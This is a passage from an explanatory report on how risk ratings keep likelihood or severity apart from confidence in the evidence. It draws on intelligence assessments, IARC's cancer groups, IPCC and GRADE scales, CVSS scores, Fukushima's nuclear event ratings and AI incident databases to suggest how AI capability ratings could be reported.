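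In the 2014 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser also propose a narrower meaning for confidence. They argue that a vague label such as "low confidence" is of little use to someone who must decide immediately, and that decision-makers need to know how far the estimate might move if they wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this the estimate's responsiveness.

They illustrate it with an estimate of 70 percent that bin Laden is in the compound. In one scenario, the analysts have exhausted their sources, and their estimate in a month is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80 percent. In another, operations already under way have a 35 percent chance of proving that he is there and a 15 percent chance of proving that he is not, and otherwise leave the estimate unchanged. The average future estimate is 70 percent in both scenarios, because an analyst who expected the estimate to rise should raise it now. But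 waiting gains the President little in the first scenario and could settle the question in the second.

### Three kinds of confidence

By 2018 Friedman and Zeckhauser had concluded that responsiveness was only one of three things people mean by confidence. Another is the reliability of the available evidence, which is how far a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs. The third is the range of reasonable opinion, which is how widely sensible people could differ.

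Poor evidence and disagreement don't always mean that more research would change a judgment. Nobody has reliable evidence about the chance of another global financial crisis within ten years, and reasonable people disagree about it, but another month of study would hardly change anyone's mind. The evidence about Model B is also poor and open to disagreement, yet more tests could change its rating completely. "Low confidence" would describe both judgments, even though there is much point in waiting for more evidence only in the case of Model B.

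Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials respond to these differences. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College, a US school for mid-career officers and civilian officials. The response rate was 88 percent. Each respondent read scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60 or 75 percent. Three other statements described how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether more investigation could substantially change their view. Friedman and Zeckhauser randomly varied the probability and the content of each statement, and presented the three statements in random order.

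Respondents then used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with four statements about whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public. The probability and each of the three kinds of confidence had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four answers. The effect of reliability on approval narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), while the effects of the probability and the other two kinds of confidence met it.

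In the answers about delay, when analysts said their view could change, respondents wanted more information whether the analysts disagreed (an average score of 5.32) or not (5.19). When analysts said their view was unlikely to change, disagreement made a clear difference, with scores of 5.01 with it and 4.31 without it. Officials seem to have considered first whether they would learn anything by waiting and, if not, whether the experts agreed.

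In a second survey, 1,000 members of the public, recruited online, made political forecasts and rated each one for all three kinds of confidence on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points. The differences depended on the question, so they weren't just noise. On whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, respondents said that they had unusually good evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but also that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree.

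These results are encouraging for two-part ratings, but the War College respondents read full sentences explaining what evidence the analysts had, where they disagreed and what might change, so they never had to interpret the words "low confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser also caution that a survey cannot reproduce the pressures of a real decision.

### What readers do with the labels

Readers who get only the labels do much worse at keeping likelihood and confidence apart. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) tested whether people treat likelihood terms and confidence terms as independent. They ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Both the analysts and the other participants consistently confused the two kinds of terms.

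Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an event at 70 percent. High confidence might suggest a range of 65 to 75 percent, and low confidence a range of 50 to 90. Lower confidence should widen the range but leave its centre at 70. Irwin and Mandel found instead that confidence terms affected where people placed the estimate more than how wide they made the range.

Readers of a two-part danger rating could make the same mistake. If a company labelled Model B "High capability, low confidence", some readers might lower the capability to "Medium" in their heads because the confidence is low, which would defeat the purpose of separating the two scores.

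Likelihood terms cause problems even on their own. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when they had to state a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound separately. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets on the British terms plus the American "roughly even chance". The participants used a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group to judge how likely each was to be a member, and did not fully follow the official meanings of the terms. Replacing the words with darker or thicker lines didn't improve agreement between participants.

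*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers, and words with numbers as ways to state probability in an experiment with 1,202 people. Both formats that included numbers did better than words alone on three measures of agreement with the official scheme. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, observe that readers often ignore guidelines for interpreting these words, so publishing a table of definitions may not be enough. One of the formats they tested puts the percentage in the sentence, right after the term.

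Kent's office once took a similar precaution with a table it did not trust. Officials had demanded figures on how a foreign power might divide nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts supplied the figures in a table with written warnings, and printed across it in red that nobody should use the table without those warnings. A danger rating can lose its caveats in the same way when someone copies it from a company's report into a headline.

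### COVID-19 and "low confidence"

US intelligence agencies stated likelihood and confidence separately in their public assessments of the origin of COVID-19. In a summary released in August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. One agency, later identified as the FBI, judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident, and others were undecided. In early 2023 it emerged that the Department of Energy had moved from undecided to favoring a laboratory origin, with low confidence. The CIA did the same in January 2025, also with low confidence, and added that both explanations remained plausible.

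By "low confidence", the agencies meant that they leaned one way on poor evidence. The phrase cannot mean "unlikely" here, because the Council would then have been calling a natural origin both most likely and unlikely. Since other agencies leaned the other way with the same label, a reader who learned only that "the CIA favours a lab leak" would be badly misled about what the government knew.

The *Wall Street Journal* broke the Energy Department story under a headline that called a lab leak the most likely origin of Covid-19, and mentioned the low confidence only in the article. Someone who read only the headline would have mistaken a tentative change of mind for a finding. Readers could just as easily make the opposite error, because in everyday English, having low confidence in a theory means doubting it. Someone who read the CIA's statement that way would have concluded that the agency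 thought a laboratory origin was unlikely, when it had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one.

Both the 2021 summary and the CIA's statement made matters worse by putting "low confidence" and a likelihood in the same sentence, which Directive 203 tells analysts to avoid. Two sentences might have read: "A laboratory origin is somewhat more likely than a natural one. The evidence is poor, and we could easily change our minds." A headline writer could still have dropped the second sentence, but nobody could have taken this wording to mean that a laboratory origin was unlikely.

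### Does confidence just repeat likelihood?

Some critics inside the intelligence agencies think the concept itself is the problem and that better wording won't fix it. NIU argues that the factors behind a confidence level are the same ones that determine the probability, so nobody can clearly say what the confidence level adds. In the first of its two invented examples, analysts say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, which is plausible. In the second, they say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade. NIU calls the second nonsensical, presumably because analysts with poor evidence shouldn't be almost certain.

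A real case comes close to the combination NIU dismisses. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President Bush on a nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert. As Friedman and Zeckhauser recount from Hayden's memoir, he thought the reactor was obviously part of a weapons programme. But nobody could find the rest of the programme, such as a plant to extract the plutonium, so he gave Bush the judgment with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat and that low confidence in a weapons programme made a strike very hard to justify, and he decided against one.

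Hayden was nearly certain because of what he knew about reactors and governments in general, and he had low confidence because he had little direct evidence about this programme. A doctor can likewise tell a patient, before running any tests, that he almost certainly doesn't have a very rare disease. NIU's example sounds absurd because general knowledge can hardly ever make an invasion tomorrow almost certain, so the certainty would have to come from specific evidence. The two judgments therefore do overlap, but the overlap depends on the question and mostly disappears towards the middle of the scale. For example, a 50 percent estimate for a candidate can come from excellent polls or from no study at all.

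The objection is weaker against a rating that separates capability from evidence. Unlike a capability level, a probability of 99 percent already implies something about how much the analyst knows. It is therefore not odd for Model C to have few tests that point to the highest level.

The complaint that confidence is ill-defined is harder to answer. According to NIU, some agencies considered only the quality of the sources, while others also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that the official definitions are vague and question some of the factors they include. For example, agencies have treated the number of sources as a sign of confidence, but one decisive source can be enough, just as one credible witness can justify a conviction.

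The critics and defenders differ mainly over what to do about this. *Looking at the Fine Print*, a commentary from Saylor Academy on the 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, argues that confidence must mean something other than likelihood there, because the estimate already had separate terms for likelihood. Friedman and Zeckhauser would keep the confidence judgment but break it into its parts. NIU's four options are to tighten the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing. It doubts that tighter guidance would be enough, since years of revisions had failed to end the confusion. Most reports also seem to default to "moderate" confidence, it notes, which gives readers no way to tell a well-supported judgment from a weak one.

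## What happened when cancer, climate and medical bodies graded evidence?

Scientific advisers face the same problem as intelligence analysts, but they publish their rules, evidence and ratings. Three of their schemes are natural experiments in separating evidence from danger. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), grades only the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence separately from the size of an effect and from the strength of the panel's advice.

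### How IARC grades evidence

IARC brings experts together to judge whether a substance, a virus or an occupation can cause cancer. In its rules, IARC (2019) distinguishes a hazard, which is anything capable of causing cancer, from a risk, which is the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. The experts grade only the evidence that something is a hazard. They consider studies of people and laboratory animals, as well as evidence about mechanisms, such as whether a chemical damages DNA.

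| Group | Label | Usual basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carcinogenic to humans | sufficient evidence in humans | tobacco, asbestos, processed meat |
| 2A | probably carcinogenic | limited evidence in humans, plus sufficient evidence in animals or strong evidence about mechanisms | red meat, night shift work |
| 2B | possibly carcinogenic | only one of the three kinds of evidence that count towards 2A | aspartame, radiation from mobile phones |
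| 3 | not classifiable | anything weaker | coffee |

Evidence in humans is "sufficient" when researchers have ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that some other difference between the groups, such as how much they smoke, produced the result. The evidence is "limited" when a causal link is credible but chance, bias or confounding could still explain the result.

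IARC's terms are easy to misread. "Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning, so "probably carcinogenic" doesn't mean a chance above 50 percent. "Strong" evidence about mechanisms means that the evidence is good, not that the substance is potent. Group 3 doesn't mean "safe". In 2019 IARC dropped Group 4, which was for substances that probably do not cause cancer. A substance with many reassuring studies now shares Group 3 with one that hardly anyone has studied, although the experts may add a sentence saying which it is.

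### Bacon and cigarettes

In October 2015, IARC put processed meat, such as bacon and ham, in Group 1 after 22 experts considered more than 800 studies and concluded that it causes bowel cancer. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a set of questions and answers about the decision, explained that being in the same group as tobacco and asbestos did not make processed meat equally dangerous.

Smoking causes far more cancer than processed meat does. Each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 percent. In Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015), the statistician David Spiegelhalter puts this in absolute terms. About 6 in every 100 people would normally get bowel cancer, and about 7 would if all 100 ate a three-rasher bacon sandwich every day of their lives. Smoking a pack a day raises the chance of lung cancer from around 1 in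 100 to more than 20 in 100. Worldwide, researchers attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat and about 1 million to tobacco.

Red meat went into Group 2A, one step below processed meat, because the evidence that it causes cancer was weaker. Yet the same researchers estimated that if it does, diets high in red meat could account for 50,000 deaths a year, more than processed meat. Anyone who read the groups as a ranking of danger may therefore have put the two foods in the wrong order.

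Many people did read the groups that way. Four days before the announcement, the *Daily Mail* reported that health chiefs were about to rule bacon, burgers and sausages "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes". The *Guardian* wrote that a UN body had placed processed meats among the "most carcinogenic substances". Kmietowicz (2015), *Processed meats are carcinogenic, says new review of evidence*, a news item in the medical journal BMJ, made the same mistake when it placed processed meats in the "same risk group" as cigarettes. The *Irish Times*, in *WHO*, quoted a WHO spokesman, Gregory Härtl, as saying that people had misinterpreted the message. He called it a "shortcoming" of the classification that tobacco and processed meat were in the same group.

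IARC's press release gave journalists the 18 percent figure, but the group label was shorter and more striking, and it came with a ready-made comparison to other things in the group. The statistics website Understanding Uncertainty observed that when IARC put mobile phones in Group 2B in 2011, newspapers could choose the comparison that suited their story. They could make phones sound dangerous by mentioning exhaust fumes and DDT, or harmless by mentioning talcum powder and coffee, which was then in the same group.

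Explaining the difference between hazard and risk may not be enough to prevent this. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* describes an experiment in which people read short texts about mobile phones, framed as either hazard identification or a full risk assessment. Most people took both versions for a risk assessment. One possible reason is that the hazard version also used the word "risk", which limits what the experiment can show. Professionals confuse the terms too. At the start of a training course for food-industry professionals, fewer than a third could define hazard and risk correctly.

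In these cases, people took strong evidence for a small danger as a sign that the danger was large. Intelligence analysts and other readers erred in the same direction in the experiments, where they let a confidence term change their estimate of likelihood.

### Two verdicts on aspartame

In 2023 IARC assessed aspartame, a sweetener in many diet drinks, and put it in Group 2B because of limited evidence linking it to liver cancer. This time a second body, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), assessed how much people could safely consume. JECFA met two weeks after IARC's experts, and both bodies published their results on 14 July.

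JECFA kept its existing aspartame limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The joint press release, IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), expressed this limit in cans of diet drink. A person weighing 70 kilograms can have 2,800 milligrams a day, and a can contains 200 to 300 milligrams, so it would take more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit. Readers now had a quantity to compare with their own habits, along with the label "possibly carcinogenic". IARC had already told readers to look at both findings together in its *Aspartame Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2023), published before the results.

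Professionals could easily use both assessments. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC and JEFCA summary on aspartame*, the chief scientific adviser of Britain's food regulator accepted that the evidence of a link with cancer was limited and also said that aspartame was safe at permitted levels. But in a trade magazine article, *WHO Releases Results of Hazard and Risk Assessment on Aspartame, Associations Comment*, Barbanel (2023) reported that IARC and JECFA had reached "different conclusions", as if they had disagreed, when they had mostly answered different questions. Nobody has systematically compared the coverage of aspartame with that of processed meat, so it is unclear how much the joint release helped.

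Many people seem to treat suspected causes of cancer as established ones, whatever IARC publishes. Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the uncertainties*, analysed a survey that asked 1,520 Swedes whether each of 12 things with limited or inconclusive evidence increases the risk of cancer. For food additives, 63 percent said yes, and for stress, 51 percent did. The survey did not mention IARC's groups, and its only answers were "yes", "no" and "do not know", so people who thought the evidence was suggestive had no way to say so.

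### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

The IPCC has tried to give readers both pieces of information, but its early scales overlapped. In its 2007 report, "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct and "high confidence" meant about 8 in 10, which made confidence a second scale of likelihood. The panel revised its rules in 2010, partly to distinguish the measures more clearly, as IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) explains.

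*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) no longer assigns numbers to confidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

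No formula converts the ratings for evidence and agreement into a confidence level, and authors may assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. A large body of evidence that experts interpret in conflicting ways could get "medium confidence", and so could a few studies that all agree. The confidence level therefore also merges two scores into one, although authors can avoid this by reporting evidence and agreement separately.

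The IPCC uses separate terms for likelihood. "Virtually certain" means a probability of 99 to 100 percent, "very likely" 90 to 100, "likely" 66 to 100, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66. Matching terms cover probabilities below 33 percent. These ranges overlap, unlike the ones American intelligence analysts use. The IPCC can call an event with a 95 percent chance "likely", but an American analyst would have to call it "almost certain" or "very likely".

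Authors sometimes use both scales in one sentence. The 2013 report on the physical science called 1983–2012 "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, with "medium confidence" in brackets. This format is clearer than "we have medium confidence that it is likely", but a reader could still combine the two judgments because they are so close together. Under the guidance, though, authors should in most cases give either a confidence level or a quantified uncertainty. Many findings therefore have only one of the two ratings, and the reader has to work out which one it is.

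IPCC authors have also had trouble with this choice. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics found the scheme inconsistently applied in the panel's Fifth Assessment Report, and that the distinctions between its three sets of terms (for evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) were still unclear. Janzwood then examined the next three special reports and how their authors interpreted the rules. The use of confidence terms had kept growing, and authors were still confused about how the scales fit together. The IPCC did not update the guidance before starting its next full assessment.

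The scheme has handled one difficult case well. In 2021 the IPCC projected that under very high emissions, sea level would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", because scientists understand ice sheets poorly, and it assigned low confidence to this larger figure. Readers could therefore see both figures. A precautionary score would have replaced the projection with the larger figure, while a discounting score might have left the larger figure out.

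### GRADE and the reasons behind a grade

Under GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), a panel rates the certainty of evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. It rates outcomes separately because a drug's effect on blood pressure may be well established while its effect on deaths is not. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, usually starts at "high", and evidence from observational studies, which compare people who made their own choices, usually starts at "low". The panel then looks for reasons to change the rating.

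| Reason | Direction | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | down | researchers designed or ran the studies badly |
| Inconsistency | down | results differ widely and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | down | the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those the panel cares about |
| Imprecision | down | few patients took part, or the range of plausible effects is wide |
| Publication bias | down | researchers have probably left unfavourable results unpublished |
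| Large effect | up | the treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves the risk |
| Dose–response | up | more exposure goes with more effect |
| Opposing confounding | up | known distortions would have hidden the effect, yet it still appears |

Under GRADE, a serious problem with the evidence lowers its rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two. A fivefold change in risk can raise the rating by two levels. Panels still have to judge what counts as serious. *The Burden of Proof studies* (Zheng, Afshin and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can run GRADE as an algorithm.

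The first reason for rating up makes certainty partly depend on effect size. Zheng and colleagues estimate that people who have smoked a pack a day for about 51 years have around 13 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Evidence from these observational studies would start at "low", but an effect this large could raise it to "high". The reasoning is sound, because hidden differences between smokers and non-smokers could hardly produce a thirteenfold gap. Such differences between people who eat a lot of bacon and people who don't could more easily produce an 18 percent gap. Similarly, if a model helped 40 of 50 novices finish a laboratory task that only 2 of 50 managed without it, a small flaw in the trial would hardly matter.

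Some related scales tie strength of evidence to size of effect even more closely. *Ultra-Processed Food Intake Is Associated with Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease in Adults* uses NutriGrade, which combines eight items, including effect size and dose–response, into a single credibility score. Even a well-conducted study therefore loses points if the effect is small.

GRADE panels rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A strong recommendation means nearly all informed patients would want to follow it, and a weak one means many would but a good number would not. To decide the strength, the panel considers benefits, harms, costs, what patients value and how certain the evidence is. It can strongly recommend a treatment when, for example, patients would probably die without it, even if the evidence is still rated as low-certainty.

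In 2019 a group called NutriRECS used GRADE to assess red and processed meat and suggested that adults continue eating both at current levels, a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. According to Scientific American's *New System Ranks Evidence for Health Risks of Eating Red Meat*, critics attacked the group's methods and its failure to disclose one author's ties to the beef industry, an omission the journal later corrected. IARC had rated the evidence on processed meat "sufficient", and the two ratings differ partly because IARC can accept observational studies as sufficient evidence, while GRADE starts them near the bottom of its scale.

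### Stars that merge the two

Zheng and colleagues instead designed one score for both effect size and strength of evidence. For each pair of a risk factor and a disease, they calculate the smallest effect reasonably consistent with the data, then convert it into one to five stars. For harmful factors, two stars mean that this smallest effect is an increase in risk of up to 15 percent, and five stars mean an increase of more than 85 percent. Wide disagreement between studies lowers the score, so it is a discounting score, though a more careful one than a level multiplied by a confidence.

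Smoking and lung cancer get five stars, and so do high blood pressure and heart disease. The cautious estimates are almost the same, with risk increases of 107 and 101 percent. But smoking has a much larger average effect, and its results vary hugely between studies, while the blood pressure results agree closely. Vegetables and unprocessed red meat both get two stars for heart disease. Studies consistently find that vegetables offer some protection, while the cautious estimate for red meat is a 1 percent increase in risk, just enough to avoid a single star. Jeff Stanaway, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that one or two stars mean "either that the evidence is very mixed or that the association is rather weak". *Global, regional and national estimates of the burden of childhood asthma*, which uses the same method, explains that more stars mean "a greater effect size and/or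 stronger evidence".

Glenn, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Concerns about the Burden of Proof studies*, object that the link between smoking and heart disease gets only three stars, although the evidence comes from 60 studies and heavy smokers can have more than five times the normal risk. The link between smoking and lower back pain gets the same rating from six studies, with no clear evidence of causation. Glenn and colleagues mainly blame the statistical method, which they think exaggerates uncertainty, but they also call the stars too simple and fear that low ratings will weaken sound health advice. Zheng and colleagues' design partly addresses these objections, since they recommend reporting the average effect alongside the cautious one. They also warn policy-makers not to ignore risks with one or two stars.

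Haile, Harding and McGlaughlin (2025), in *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat, sugar-sweetened beverages*, gave the link between processed meat and bowel cancer two stars out of five, based on a cautious estimate of at least a 7 percent increase in risk. IARC had put processed meat in Group 1, its top group, because of the same link. The two ratings are consistent, because a small effect can have good evidence behind it, but a reader who saw only "Group 1" and "two stars" would think that scientists had changed their minds.

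### What an AI rating could borrow

Separate scores let IARC raise a new suspicion about aspartame without forcing JECFA to lower its limit. Readers still mistook the grade for evidence for a grade for danger, especially when it appeared alone. If an AI company published only "strong evidence" for Model D, the invented model that months of tests had placed at level 2 of 5, it could cause the same kind of alarm as IARC did over bacon. It would do better to give both findings together, as the joint release on aspartame did, and write "strong evidence that Model D is at level 2". To avoid the problem with IARC's Group 3, a company also needs different labels for a model that nobody has tested and one that showed little capability in thorough tests.

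A company could copy the way the IPCC reported sea level, giving a best estimate first and then the worse outcome that it could not rule out, with the confidence for each. It should not let authors choose between scales, as the IPCC does. If authors may leave out half of a two-part rating, many will, and readers won't know whether the missing half was unknown or just omitted.

GRADE's most useful feature is its list of reasons for lowering certainty. Suppose a company started both Model A and Model B at "high" certainty. It would lower Model A one level for indirectness, because finding faults in a written procedure is not the same as working in a laboratory. It would lower Model B three levels: one for the same indirectness, one for imprecision because the model made only five attempts, and one because a refusal and a garbled answer spoiled two of those attempts. The ratings would be "High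 capability, moderate certainty" for Model A and "High capability, very low certainty" for Model B. Both models could still get the same safeguards, since that is a separate decision, and Model B's developer would know which faults in the testing to fix first.

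## Do incident severity scales separate harm from proof?

Unlike a company estimating what could happen with a new model, someone who rates an incident is assessing what has already happened. Suppose an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency puts a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue, and he dies. The harm is clearly severe, but there are still doubts about its cause, extent and reporting. He might have died anyway, the system might have misjudged other patients without anyone noticing, and the hospital might never tell outsiders what happened. People who rate software flaws and nuclear accidents dealt with similar doubts long before anyone kept records of AI incidents.

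### A deduction for unconfirmed flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security teams, maintains it. Version 3.1 could produce a discounting score, in which weak evidence lowers the number.

Analysts first gave the flaw a base score, which depended on how easily attackers could exploit it and how much damage they could do. Under the formula in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, analysts could then multiply the base score by three factors and round the result up to one decimal place. Two factors covered the maturity of any attack code and the availability of a fix. The third, report confidence, covered how sure people were that the flaw existed and that the published details were right.

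| Report confidence | Typical evidence | Factor | Result for a base score of 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | the vendor admits the flaw, or others can reproduce it | 1.00 | 9.8 |
| Reasonable | researchers have published many details but aren't sure of the root cause | 0.96 | 9.5 |
| Unknown | people report crashes or other effects but don't know or agree on the cause | 0.92 | 9.1 |
| Not defined | the analyst has too little information to choose, or left the field out | 1.00 | 9.8 |

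With the other two factors at 1, the lowest result is 9.8 × 0.92 = 9.016, which rounds up to 9.1. Scores of 9.0 and above count as "Critical", so the flaw keeps the top label even if nobody knows its cause. A flaw with a base score of 9.6 would fall to 8.9 and become "High". A fully confirmed flaw with a base score of 9.1 would get the same final score as the doubtful flaw with a base score of 9.8.

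These errors are small because the deduction never exceeds 8 percent. Readers could also reverse the deduction, since FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the inputs with it. The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. Choosing "Unknown" lowered the score, but leaving the field blank gave the same result as if the vendor had confirmed the flaw.

The report confidence factor also mixed evidence with danger. FIRST noted that it suggests how much technical knowledge attackers have. A well-documented flaw may therefore deserve a higher score because the documentation helps attackers.

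FIRST dropped the report confidence factor in version 4.0. The only explanation in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) is a remark in brackets, "usually C", where C stands for Confirmed. Confirmed counted as 1, so the factor rarely changed a score. FIRST therefore seems to have removed it because it added little information, not because it objected to mixing evidence with severity. Boechat, Ribas and colleagues (2021), in *Is Vulnerability Report Confidence Redundant?*, had already argued that people could infer report confidence from the other two factors. This is plausible, since working attack code shows that a flaw exists, and a vendor that issues a fix has in effect admitted it.

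Version 4.0 has a different kind of label, which shows what information went into a score. "CVSS-B" means the analyst used only the base measures, and "CVSS-BTE" means the analyst also considered current threats and the user's own systems. Neither label shows how well anyone has confirmed the flaw. Security teams that still want to record this can use CERT/CC's *Report Confidence*, which lists the same grades separately, without multipliers.

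### Fukushima's rising number

The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials often have to rate an accident while it is still going on, so they call their early ratings provisional. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator gave the Fukushima Daiichi plant four provisional ratings in about a month.

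| Date in 2011 | Highest rating | What had happened at the plant | What officials knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| night of 11–12 March | 3 | cooling had failed, and fuel in reactor 1 was already melting | cooling had failed |
| 12 March | 4 | hydrogen had exploded at reactor 1 | radioactive material had escaped |
| 18 March | 5 | more explosions had followed on 14 and 15 March, and fuel in reactors 2 and 3 had melted | three reactors had serious fuel damage |
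| 12 April | 7 | releases had fallen far below their mid-March peak | the total release was very large |

The rating rose from 3 to 4 after the explosion at reactor 1. The rise to 5 also reflected real damage, but most of it was at least three days old. By the time the rating rose from 5 to 7, the plant was releasing much less radioactive material than before. Two Japanese agencies had now estimated the total release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity, here converted to an equivalent amount of iodine-131). Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels. The regulator also began to rate the site as a whole instead of each reactor separately.

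Anyone who followed only the severity rating would have thought that the Fukushima accident got much worse in April. They might also have thought it was as bad as Chernobyl, the only other accident at level 7, although the regulator estimated that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material.

The early ratings of the Fukushima accident were too low because officials based them on what they could establish at the time. On 15 March 2011, the French nuclear safety authority put the accident at level 6, while Japan's official rating was still 4. Officials called the early ratings provisional, so people knew they might change, but not in which direction or by how much. A rating of "at least 4, and possibly 6 or higher" would have summarized the evidence better.

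### What AI incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm from AI systems, mostly from news stories. Its definition of an incident begins with "an alleged harm or near harm event", as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Editors can therefore include a case before anyone has proved it, so readers can infer little about the strength of the evidence from a case's inclusion.

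One of the database's several classification schemes, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Its levels for tangible harm are an event, a near miss and an "issue", which is a less immediate danger. There are also options for no harm and for unclear cases. These levels describe how close the harm came to happening rather than how bad it was, so a broken toe and a death are both harm events.

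Another scheme classifies the technical causes of failures and marks each one "known" or "potential". If investigators suspected that the hospital's system had learned from too few heart attack cases, they could record that cause as potential. The scheme thus separates a proposed cause from the strength of the evidence for it, but it doesn't rate severity. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any single scheme to the whole database.

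Doubt about what happened can also affect the severity rating itself. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the database's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings because information was incomplete. They may have agreed about how bad a given harm would be but guessed differently about what had happened.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds its own ratings to the database's reports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. Each kind gets separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so every incident has 30 severity ratings. Other columns record confidence and note missing information.

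The three types of severity mix causation with evidence, although this looks like a two-part rating. "Direct" and "indirect" describe how the AI system led to the harm, while "inferred" describes the basis for the rating. In the hospital case, the man's death would be a direct harm and his family's loss of income an indirect one, and both could be well documented. If the incident report only suggested that other patients had died too, those deaths would be inferred harms, even if the system had caused them directly.

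The ranking of harms can change depending on whether severity covers only recorded harm (direct severity) or also inferred harm (inferred severity). Giudici and colleagues calculated a score that rises as more incidents fall in the upper part of the severity scale. Financial harm ranked fourth of the ten kinds on direct severity, with a score of 0.306, but first on inferred severity, with 0.368.

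Giudici and colleagues then combined all three types of severity in other indices. These put environmental harm first and malicious content last, the reverse of their positions on direct severity. The order changed because the combined indices measure how unevenly incidents are distributed over the severity levels, so they are high when nearly every incident gets the same rating, even a low one. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

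The tracker records confidence in its own column, but Giudici and colleagues did not use it in any of these scores when they summarised the data, so a doubtful rating of 5 counts as much as a well-supported one.

### Hazards, incidents and the duty to report

The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. (Unlike IARC, the OECD uses "hazard" for an event.) If a nurse had noticed the system's mistake and treated the man in time, the case would have been a hazard.

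The distinction between an AI incident and a hazard depends on whether harm happened, not on how good the evidence is. A hospital could have complete records of a hazard and hardly any of an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD's public monitor uses language models to sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. None of these categories fits a case where a man has died and nobody knows whether the AI system contributed.

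Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so it can't wait for proof that the system was the cause.

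The law also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns of the incident. The provider has 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects its system was a cause, which is an even lower standard of proof than reasonable likelihood.

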